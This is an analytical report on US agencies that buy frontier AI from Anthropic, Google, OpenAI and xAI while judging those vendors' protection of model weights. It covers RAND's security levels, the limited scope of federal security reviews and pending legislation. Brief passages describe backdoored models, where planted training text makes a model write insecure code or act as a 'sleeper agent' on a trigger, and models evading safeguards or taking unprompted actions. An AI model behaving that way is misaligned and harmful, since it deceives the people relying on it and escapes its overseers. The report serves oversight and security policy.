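# Government agencies that judge the security of AI companies they also buy from

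## Model weights, the 2025 contracts and the government's two roles

The United States government buys advanced artificial intelligence from a few companies and also judges whether those companies are secure. In 2025 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Officials in that department, and in other agencies that buy from these companies, decide whether the companies' products are safe enough to run on government systems. An agency that does both jobs is a buyer-assessor. If it needs a product, or wants it soon, it may judge the company that makes it too leniently.

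Security here means protecting model weights from theft. Most of the public evidence about agencies that assess their own suppliers concerns other things, such as the safety of government data, and only partly applies to weights.

### What weights are and why a state would steal them

Weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer starts with an architecture, which fixes how the numbers combine, and uses huge quantities of data to adjust the numbers until the model does useful work. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage and contain nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs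 only the architecture, which RAND considered harder to keep secret than the weights, and the computers to run the model.

The thief also escapes the developer's controls, because a company can't refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse or close accounts when someone is running a private copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would lack the legal, commercial and reputational reasons that companies have to be cautious.

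A rival government that stole the right weights could wipe out years of an opponent's technological lead, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, is meant to protect a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage, a model is worth more for the discoveries it makes inside the company than for what customers pay to use it, and other states would want either to have it or to stop their rivals from having it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

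The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public instance of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly (its references are to models from Meta and the French company Mistral). The small number of public cases is little reassurance, because RAND's interviewees from national security said that the great majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. For the same reason, an agency that overrates a vendor's security may not find out for years.

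Model theft is easy to confuse with tampering and with leaks of customer data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the standard information security distinction between confidentiality, which theft breaks, and integrity, which tampering breaks. Someone can tamper with a model without copying or even reaching its weights, for example by planting text in its training data so that it later writes insecure code whenever it meets a trigger phrase. A leak of customer data exposes the customer's prompts and files, but not the model.

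Real incidents do not always fit any of these. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors obtained an access key and used Anthropic models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They took no weights or customer data. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is another borderline case. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese firms of distilling American models at scale. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack, although it produces an imitation of the model's abilities rather than a copy of its weights.

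These differences give even a careful buyer less reason of its own to examine weight security than to check for tampering or leaks of customer data. If someone tampers with a model, the agency using it gets bad answers, and if customer data leaks, the agency loses its own files. By contrast, if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights from the vendor's data centre, the agency's product works as before and the harm falls on the country at large.

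### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 scheme grades a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. The right-hand column lists a small sample of the measures in RAND's benchmarks, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level (2024 scheme) | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security tools |
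| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate, opportunistic efforts | Weights on servers only; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
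| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Complete network isolation; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

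RAND offered the levels as a guide and warned against treating them as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about the same company, most of all at the levels that matter for theft by a state. That leaves a lot of room for an agency's preferences to influence its assessment, and makes it hard for an outsider to show that they have.

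Anthropic's own security standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers threats from criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The company expected to need stronger protection against determined theft by states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, put the frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. The most recent account is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarised the same report as placing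 them below level 3.

This evidence is second-hand and covers only two of the four companies that won the 2025 awards, but it is consistent with what Anthropic said about its own defences. None of these sources describes a developer as protected against a capable state. An agency that judged either company secure against such a state would need to justify that finding.

### What the government bought, and when

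The first agreement went to OpenAI. The Pentagon announced it on 16 June 2025, with a value of up to $200 million, to build prototypes for military and office work. OpenAI (2025) launched a government division the same day. (DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* dates the award to 17 June, but the contract record gives 16 June.) It was a prototype "other transaction agreement", which Congress lets the Pentagon use outside most ordinary procurement rules so that it can deal quickly with companies that do not usually sell to the military.

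On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the other three awards, to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, described all four as two-year contracts. CDAO used its own buying authority and offered the awards as proof that defence purchasing "can move at the speed of emerging technology". Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, noted that the xAI award came about a week after an update to Grok, the company's chatbot, had started it producing racist comments.

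News reports often add the four ceilings together to get $800 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is money it has legally committed, and payment comes later. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted that the total would reach $800 million only if CDAO took up every option on every contract.

The Pentagon initially obligated $1,999,998 to OpenAI, or 1% of the contract's ceiling. Total obligations were still about $2.0 million in a record from the contract database HigherGov last modified on 31 March 2026, even though the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. OpenAI may well have earned more from the Pentagon under other agreements, so this figure may not cover the whole relationship. It does suggest that contract ceilings are a poor guide to how much the Pentagon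 relies on a vendor. Dependence, meaning the cost and delay an agency would face if it had to drop a vendor, grows with use.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to bring commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 over 1.3 million people had used the platform, according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

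The Pentagon then reached agreements for classified work with xAI in February 2026 and with OpenAI at the end of that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement within hours of telling staff that a deal was taking shape, Fortune (2026) reported. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced a broader set of agreements to put AI on its classified networks. It first listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Oracle joined later that day, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud computing. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute over limits on military use had led the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk.

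The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the upper end of the Pentagon's scale for the sensitivity of data in a computing environment. The announcement did not specify where the model weights would be stored. The location matters because RAND lists a customer's own premises among the places where weights need protection, and a thief could steal them from a second, less secure copy. If a vendor installs its model on a government network, the government shares responsibility for protecting the weights and would be judging its own defences along with the vendor's.

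The terms of these agreements were still secret when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary in July 2026. Warren (2026) requested the full contract language and asked ten questions, mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and how the Pentagon had chosen its suppliers. None was about weight security. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon asked the companies for any measures to protect model weights.

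Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026. All three had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That grade applies to the environment that holds the government's data, and does not by itself establish whether the vendor's weights are secure. An official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The Pentagon also says that having several suppliers will keep it from getting locked in to one. If that works, the Pentagon should find it easier to refuse any single vendor.

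### Who buys and who judges

CDAO is the clearest case of an office that both buys AI and helps set standards for it. It awarded the 2025 contracts, and Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) describes it as the office that sets AI standards for the department. Its stated mission is to speed up the adoption of AI, so the people who write its standards work for an office whose success depends on deployment. This does not show that CDAO has ever rated the security of a vendor's model weights.

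The Pentagon's chief information officer has a more direct link to model weights, because that office defines the cybersecurity requirements for defence contractors and RAND included the strictest tier of those requirements in its SL3 benchmark. Other officials made the 2025 awards, but they answer to the same secretary as the chief information officer.

The National Security Agency (NSA) also belongs to the Defense Department. It gathers foreign intelligence and advises on how to defend against other states, as in the distillation warning it issued with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Of all these bodies, it probably knows the most about how a state would try to steal a developer's weights. Much of its buying is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it relies on the same vendors.

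On the civilian side, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole government, and it added xAI's products to its purchasing list for federal agencies on the day of the Pentagon award. GSA also houses FedRAMP, the programme that reviews the security of commercial cloud services. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered extending FedRAMP to cover AI developers. They cautioned that requirements that are too strict may drive vendors away, because vendors can choose not to sell to the government.

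The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, comes closest to being an assessor with no stake in a purchase. It tests frontier models and had no part in awarding the defence contracts. But testing how a model behaves is different from inspecting the networks, buildings and staff that protect its weights, and CAISI is part of the administration that wants the models deployed.

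For each of these bodies, the question is whether an agency that did not need the vendor would reach a different verdict on the same evidence about the vendor's weight security. The evidence has to be the same because an agency that knows more may have good reasons to reach a different answer. The difference could run either way, since a buyer that has fallen out with a vendor might judge it too harshly. Approval alone does not answer the question. An agency can recognize a weakness and accept the risk because it wants the product, which may be unwise but is different from persuading itself that the weakness isn't there.

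## What buying agencies check, and whether it reaches the weights

A federal agency usually has considerable evidence about an AI service's security before anyone there logs in. Most of it comes from four reviews: the authorization to operate (ATO), FedRAMP, the Pentagon's Impact Levels and the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. All four exist to protect the government's information. They cover model weights only where the weights are stored near that information, so they don't cover the copies a vendor keeps elsewhere.

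### Four reviews of the government's data

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written decision to accept the risk of running a system. Agencies have mostly made that decision using a process written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. Staff first describe the system and set its authorization boundary. The official is responsible for everything inside the boundary, such as servers, software and user accounts. The boundary excludes connected systems that have their own authorization.

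Staff then rate the system low, moderate or high. The rating depends on how much harm the agency's work, its property or individual people would face if the system's information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. Higher ratings require more safeguards. Assessors read the documentation, interview the people who run the system, test the safeguards and report the failures. The official receives that report with a plan for fixing the failures, and can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.

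For systems rated moderate or high, NIST calls for assessors who are independent of the people who build and run the system, though they may work for the same agency. The official who approves the system typically controls its budget or runs the operation it supports. This makes sense because that person will have to deal with the consequences of a breach or of going without the system. But it also means the buyer's interest is strongest at the last step, after the assessors have finished. If the official is too lenient, the list of failures should still be on file, and an inspector could compare it with the decision.

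FedRAMP saves each agency from repeating this work for every commercial cloud service. The vendor hires an accredited private assessor, who tests the service against a standard list of safeguards. The traditional route requires 156 safeguards for a low-impact service, 323 for a moderate one and 410 for a high one. FedRAMP's staff review the results, and agencies can rely on them when they issue their own ATOs. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, uses more automated evidence. Under its scoping rule, the vendor must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's security.

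Under that rule, the review covers the copy of the weights that answers government prompts. It is less clear whether it covers a research cluster, where the vendor trains and studies its models. If someone could alter the model there and pass the altered version into the government's service, an assessor has a reason to examine the cluster, or at least how the vendor checks files that leave it. If someone could only copy the weights there, federal data would be at no greater risk, and the rule gives the assessor no reason to examine the cluster.

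The Pentagon adds its own review for cloud services. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, grades a cloud environment by the most sensitive data it may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified material, and Level 6 is for material classified up to secret. The agency's assessors usually start from the FedRAMP evidence and then check extra requirements, such as how far the vendor separates military customers from others and who may administer the servers. If they are satisfied, the agency issues a provisional authorization, but a military office that wants to use the environment still needs an ATO from its own official. The public guide doesn't include Level 7, which the Pentagon named in its May 2026 agreements, but SiliconANGLE (2026) describes both Levels 6 and 7 as being for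 systems that can store classified information.

Model weights inside a Level 6 environment are kept on an isolated network that only cleared staff can reach, and they may well be better protected than any other copy the vendor has. But the Level 6 grade does not cover the vendor's other data centres.

The fourth review, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is the only one that starts from the contractor's own networks. At its first level, a company checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements. The second level has 110 requirements, and every three years either the company or an accredited outside firm checks them, depending on the contract. At the third level, government assessors check 24 more, which NIST designed to protect against advanced attackers. The Pentagon began writing CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and is phasing it in over three years.

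In practice, CMMC assessors look at the equipment that handles federal contract information or controlled unclassified information, and the equipment that protects it, rather than everything a vendor owns, so an assessment may not cover the weights. Controlled unclassified information is, broadly, sensitive material that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or holds. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own customers would not normally count, although weights trained on controlled military data might. A company can also put its defence work on a small separate network and have the assessors certify only that network.

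CMMC may not apply to all of the 2025 awards. The clause that adds it to contracts is in a supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. Prototype agreements like OpenAI's fall outside that regulation, and their safeguards are whatever the parties negotiate, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The Pentagon could have negotiated CMMC or something stricter into OpenAI's agreement, but no standard rule required it to.

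### A service that passes while the weights are exposed

Suppose a vendor trains a model, sells it to the Pentagon as a chat service, and keeps copies of the weights in three places. The percentages in the table are invented and represent the chance that a capable state steals the weights from each place within a year.

| Where a copy sits | Who works with it | Which reviews cover it | Invented yearly chance of theft |
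|---|---|---|---|
| Government cloud region | A small, vetted operations team | ATO, FedRAMP and Impact Level | 1% |
| Commercial cloud service | Operations engineers | Usually none | 5% |
| Research cluster | Hundreds of researchers who load, alter and copy the model | None, unless the cluster also holds defence information | 20% |

The assessors examine the government region and find strong logins, encrypted storage and complete logs. They also confirm that the model file there matches the one the vendor sent from its research cluster. They recommend approval, and the official signs. A month later, a foreign intelligence service takes over a researcher's account and copies the model from the research cluster. It now has the same weights that the Pentagon uses, although no federal data has leaked and the assessors' report is still accurate.

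If the three risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one place is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80), or 24.8%. Perfect protection for the government's copy would lower that only to 24.0%, while halving the risk at the research cluster would lower it to 15.4%. Real risks are not independent, because a thief needs only one copy and will go for the easiest, so better defences in the government region may just send the thief to another copy.

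In practice, reviews are a little broader than this. Many companies use one login system for all their staff, so an assessor who tests it for the government service also learns something about the security of the research cluster. The same is true of background checks and the team that responds to break-ins. An agency could follow up on these hints to learn about the weights, but only on its own initiative.

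Nobody in the example was biased. The agency's assessors had never looked at the place where the theft happened. An outsider who knew only that the agency had approved the service and that a foreign state had then stolen the model might suspect the agency of going easy on its supplier. Anyone who accuses a buyer-assessor of misjudging a vendor's weight security first has to show that it judged weight security at all.

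### What the Pentagon said about vetting in 2025

A company can begin work under an award months before its system receives the ATO it needs to run, so the Pentagon could make its 2025 awards before any of these reviews was complete. Soon after the awards, a reporter asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes an unnamed defence official, who replied that during the prototype work the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models". The official also said that CDAO was managing risk to safeguard "our people, our data, and our mission", and declined to say more.

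The future tense suggests that the assessment would come after the awards. That is fairly normal for prototypes, and it does not show that CDAO skipped a required check. But the official spoke of safeguarding the government's own people, data and mission, and did not mention a vendor's weights.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called the answer a missed opportunity. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, one of the offices that later merged to form CDAO. He thought the official should have said that CDAO would work closely with each company on testing and on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. He also wanted to know whether the companies had given the Pentagon their raw weights. That would be "a big deal", he said, because the government could then do much more than it can with ordinary access.

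On that point, Anthropic replied, "we do not share our model weights". OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond. Not sharing them is mostly good for security, because every extra copy has to be guarded. But the reply doesn't show how well Anthropic guarded the copies it kept, or any that ran on the servers of the cloud companies through which it planned to meet the military's data rules. To find that out, the Pentagon's assessors would need to see access lists, networks and buildings, not the weights themselves, and nothing in the official's answer suggests that anyone had asked to.

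Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, was harsher than Shanahan. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had taken with these awards, and that the department had recently halved its operational testing office. She accepted that some research contracts might not need such an assessment, but said these did because CDAO had announced them as work on critical national security challenges. She thought the assessment should be independent of the companies.

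Khlaaf based her criticism on what she inferred CDAO had checked, judging from the pace of the awards and public test results. Her examples were also of dangers other than theft: poisoned training data, hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour that an attacker could trigger later, and military data leaking through a model's answers. Even if the Pentagon had done all the testing she wanted, it could have learned very little about whether someone could steal the weights.

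### What the released contracts contain

Some of the paperwork became public in September 2026. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The pages cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text.

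The readable terms are mostly about sharing knowledge. All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform, and run exercises forecasting the risks of future models. In return, they could receive test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Some of that material would probably count as controlled information, and the Pentagon's data rules would then apply to any part of a company's network that held it.

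The arrangement also lets vendors influence how the buyer understands AI risk. Khlaaf told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. It at least weakens the evidence, because a company has little reason to disclose that its own defences are poor. But forecasting what future models might do is different from assessing the company's security, and The Intercept does not report that any vendor was asked to assess its own.

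It also doesn't report any term on protecting weights, though the redactions may hide one. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, has a section headed "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network documents, which may contain one. The government also withheld descriptions of several new deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

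One disputed passage relates indirectly to the weights. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 called for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording. The Intercept had requested only final documents. A government lawyer at first confirmed that this was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said that the document was not the final version. The February amendment has a section under the same heading, but its text is entirely blacked out.

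A special military model would have its own weights, whatever the parties signed, and someone would have to decide where to keep them and who could copy them. If the model refused fewer requests, it would also be more useful to a thief from the first day. The papers readable so far do not establish who would be responsible for guarding it.

OpenAI's account of the February agreement, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), describes a service that runs only in the cloud, with safety controls that the company operates itself. The agreement rules out edge devices, meaning equipment in the field. OpenAI says it did this to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but the restriction should also keep copies of the weights out of vehicles and drones that an enemy could capture. The contract language that OpenAI quotes covers surveillance, weapons and other high-stakes decisions, but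 not the protection of weights.

### Section 1513, clause by clause

Congress has tried to make the Pentagon check the security of more than the government's own data. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defence authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the defence secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires and then impose it on contractors.

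The definitions at the end of the section cover an AI system that the department has acquired and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of that system. The listed components include model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build the system. The duties apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. The words "or other agreement" should bring in prototype agreements, which CMMC can miss.

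For the vendor in the example, this wording probably covers the research cluster, because the weights there are part of the development of a system that the Pentagon has bought. The vendor's lawyer could reply that the Pentagon bought access to a service and never acquired the system. The lawyer could also point to the opening clause, which gives the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the department "from the use of such technologies". Any newer model that the vendor hasn't yet sold to the Pentagon falls outside the definition, even though a thief might want it more than anything else the company owns.

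The framework must cover theft, tampering, supply chains, monitoring and incident reports. It must also cover insider threats, but there the text mentions only the Pentagon's workforce, not the vendor's. Security must be proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, so a theft would count even if the Pentagon's chat service kept running perfectly. This is a change from the ATO ratings, which start from harm to the agency and to individuals.

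Congress asked for the strictest requirements on systems so capable that attackers would take a special interest in them. Those requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". In federal law, that term covers systems that handle classified information and many that serve intelligence work, military command or weapons, including some unclassified ones. The secretary, who heads the department that buys the products, can choose which kind of system to use as the model. If it were an isolated top-secret network, vendors would need something close to RAND's SL5, and the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The gap would be much smaller if the model were an ordinary military network.

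The framework must also, as far as feasible, build on NIST's publications and extend existing schemes such as CMMC, which should save vendors some duplicate paperwork. But CMMC's assessors look at equipment that holds the government's information, so the drafters would need to widen the scheme's scope as well as add safeguards. If they only added safeguards, assessments could still leave out the research cluster.

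Requirements must be narrowly tailored, and the secretary must consider their costs to the department, national security and US technological leadership. The secretary must also "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits.

There is a decent argument for this. Some of the measures in RAND's higher levels, such as complete network isolation, would make research much slower, and a country would gain little from protecting its models perfectly if a rival overtook it. Writing the trade-off into law may also make it easier to scrutinise. The act requires the secretary to design requirements so that the department can analyse competing demands "in a transparent manner", and a congressional committee could ask to see the analysis.

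The problem is that the secretary who weighs the costs has also promised speed. On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law, the same department issued three memoranda on AI. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as setting an AI agenda at wartime speed. The secretary will therefore probably give delay heavy weight. If the final requirements are weak, the department can say that it weighed the costs as Congress instructed, and outsiders without the analysis could not tell whether its judgment was honest.

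Still, this paragraph is about how strict to make the requirements. It does not allow anyone to find that a vendor meets a requirement that it fails. Once a standard is written, a buyer that badly wants a product can grant an exception, which leaves a record, or misreport the vendor's security, which is much more serious than setting weak requirements.

There seems to be no standard to apply yet. The act sets no deadline for the framework, but it required the secretary to update the defence committees on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published either the framework or the update by early December 2026. Congress did not ask for a public version of the update, so the Pentagon may have sent it privately. Section 1513 places duties only on the secretary, and will not bind vendors until the department finishes the framework and writes it into its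 purchasing rules or contracts.

Two neighbouring provisions are less direct. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), also from the U.S. Congress, gave the secretary the same 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address tampering, data leaks and "model extraction", which usually means reconstructing a model from its answers, as in distillation. The section also ordered a review of the department's own AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. Congress asked the Pentagon to identify gaps in its own defences, which matters for weights if vendors install models on government networks, but it did not ask for a review of the vendors' research clusters.

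Section 1533 sets up what Legis1, a legislative information service, describes as a cross-functional team for assessing AI models. In a commentary on the act, the Institute for Law & AI lists the assessment framework and the section 1513 requirements among the notable provisions. A permanent team would give the department people who know the models well, but they could study a model thoroughly without ever visiting the place where its developer keeps the weights.

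### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A bill from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would have the Pentagon ask vendors directly who can access their weights. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would give the defence secretary 180 days to issue rules on what large AI contractors must report (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

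The rules would cover companies that have AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. All four of the 2025 awards have ceilings of $200 million, but much would depend on how officials valued the deals. If they counted only the money committed, OpenAI's first agreement would fall far below the threshold, with about $2 million committed as of March 2026.

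A covered company would have to describe the security measures around its models and disclose who has access to the weights and to training. It would also have to report suspected incidents, unauthorized access, theft and sabotage, and cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least once every 90 days, the company would have to certify that all this information was still accurate and complete. It would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after finding the problem material.

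The access list would help most. In the earlier example, the Pentagon would learn that hundreds of researchers could copy the model, which its assessors had no reason to find out when they reviewed the government service. The regular certificates would also help, because staff and systems at these companies change so quickly that an answer from January may be wrong by June.

The 72-hour limit is weaker than it sounds because it starts when the company discovers the theft, which may be long after it happened. As Vincent describes the bill, companies would also certify their own reports, and the security guidance that accompanies the reporting rules would be voluntary. A company could therefore report that its weights were poorly protected and still comply fully.

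All of these reports would go to the buyer. They might not make the Pentagon any stricter, but they would leave a record of what the department knew and when. If officials then described the vendor as secure, Congress or an inspector general could compare that claim with the vendor's own account, which may not exist today.

Vincent reported the bill on 8 October 2026, and it still appears to be only a proposal. Some of its ideas go back to *S. 4656* (Gillibrand, 2026), a broader bill proposed on 2 June that would set new rules for the Pentagon's use of AI. The Senate referred that bill to its Armed Services Committee. According to a summary by the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, it includes the same 72-hour and seven-day limits and a duty to state whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights. The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, so people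 outside the department buying the product would learn of a theft. PolicyRisk listed no cosponsors.

In June, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed a House amendment to the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 (Jackson 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would require the Pentagon to issue guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage within 180 days, assess the risks within a year and report to Congress by July 2028. The amendment covers staff vetting, access controls and monitoring, all of which would help protect weights. However, contractors would not have to adopt any of the guidance, and they would have no duty to report. An earlier subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

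In the Senate, Banks seems to have secured a provision closer to his own bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he describes a bipartisan provision in the defence act that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* listed the Senate's version of the act, S. 4784, as still in committee in June. It is unclear whether the House adopted Jackson's amendment, or whether Congress had chosen between mandatory reports and voluntary guidance by early December 2026. If Congress chooses voluntary guidance, the Pentagon will still learn about its vendors' weight security mainly from what they choose to disclose.

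## When a buyer's interest counts as a conflict of interest

Officials at the buying agency have to decide whether a vendor protects its model weights well enough, however much the vendor discloses about them. Calling this a conflict of interest is imprecise, because the term covers several situations, some of which involve neither misconduct nor a mistake.

### What makes a conflict structural

Medicine has a careful definition of a conflict of interest because doctors and researchers often have ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a primary interest as the purpose of a professional's job, such as protecting a patient's health. A secondary interest is something else the professional might want, such as money or recognition, and is usually legitimate. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create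 a risk that the secondary interest will have too much influence on a judgment about the primary one, whether or not it does. The National Academies apply the same test to institutions.

In a structural conflict of interest, the secondary interest belongs to the organisation, and no official gains personally. When an agency reviews the security of a vendor it buys from, the primary interest is an accurate finding, and the secondary interest is the agency's wish to have the product, or to have it soon.

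An agency's wish to deploy a model creates a conflict of interest when the agency estimates the risk that the model will be stolen. Only accuracy should count in that estimate, and the army's need for a chatbot has no bearing on whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights. Equipping the armed forces is also a duty, however, so an official who then weighs the model's military benefit against the risk of theft faces what the National Academies call a "conflict of obligation", a choice between two duties that both have a plausible claim to come first. An authorization to operate (ATO) can make the estimate and the choice hard to separate, because one signature may rest on both.

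Suppose an official approves a vendor even though a capable state could break into the vendor's research cluster. The approval alone does not show why the official gave it.

| Explanation | Why the official approved | What the official believed about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | The vendor paid for the approval | Possibly the truth, which the official hid |
| Personal conflict | The official owns shares in the vendor, for example | Perhaps too rosy a view |
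| Structural conflict | The official's agency wants the product | Perhaps too rosy a view |
| Honest error | The assessors missed the weakness or misread the evidence | Too rosy a view, but nobody's interest caused it |
| Risk acceptance | The official thought the benefit outweighed the danger | The truth |

A fair assessor will sometimes pass a weak vendor and sometimes fail a strong one, so a long run of mistakes in the buyer's favour would look suspicious. But outsiders do not see all the mistakes. They may learn that a weak vendor passed if it suffers a theft, but a strong vendor that wrongly fails just loses a sale. Even a fair agency could therefore appear lenient to someone who counts only the mistakes that become public.

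### Which rules bind whom

American law is strictest about individuals. The U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012) chapter covers bribery in section 201 and officials' own financial conflicts in section 208. Section 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, applies to executive branch officers and employees. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994), they may not participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that will affect their own finances, or those of certain people with whom they have outside ties. An official with a large holding of Google shares would generally have to stay out of a decision about Gemini, but section 208 would not exclude an official just because their office's reputation depends on Gemini.

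Contractors are covered by separate rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whose *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026) sets out how contracting officers should identify and resolve conflicts in the companies they hire. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have defined three kinds of conflict: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that a later rewrite of the regulation's ethics chapter left the proposal out. Starting 17 February 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) moved the Pentagon's contracting officers to a revised chapter on contractor qualifications, where these conflict rules have traditionally appeared.

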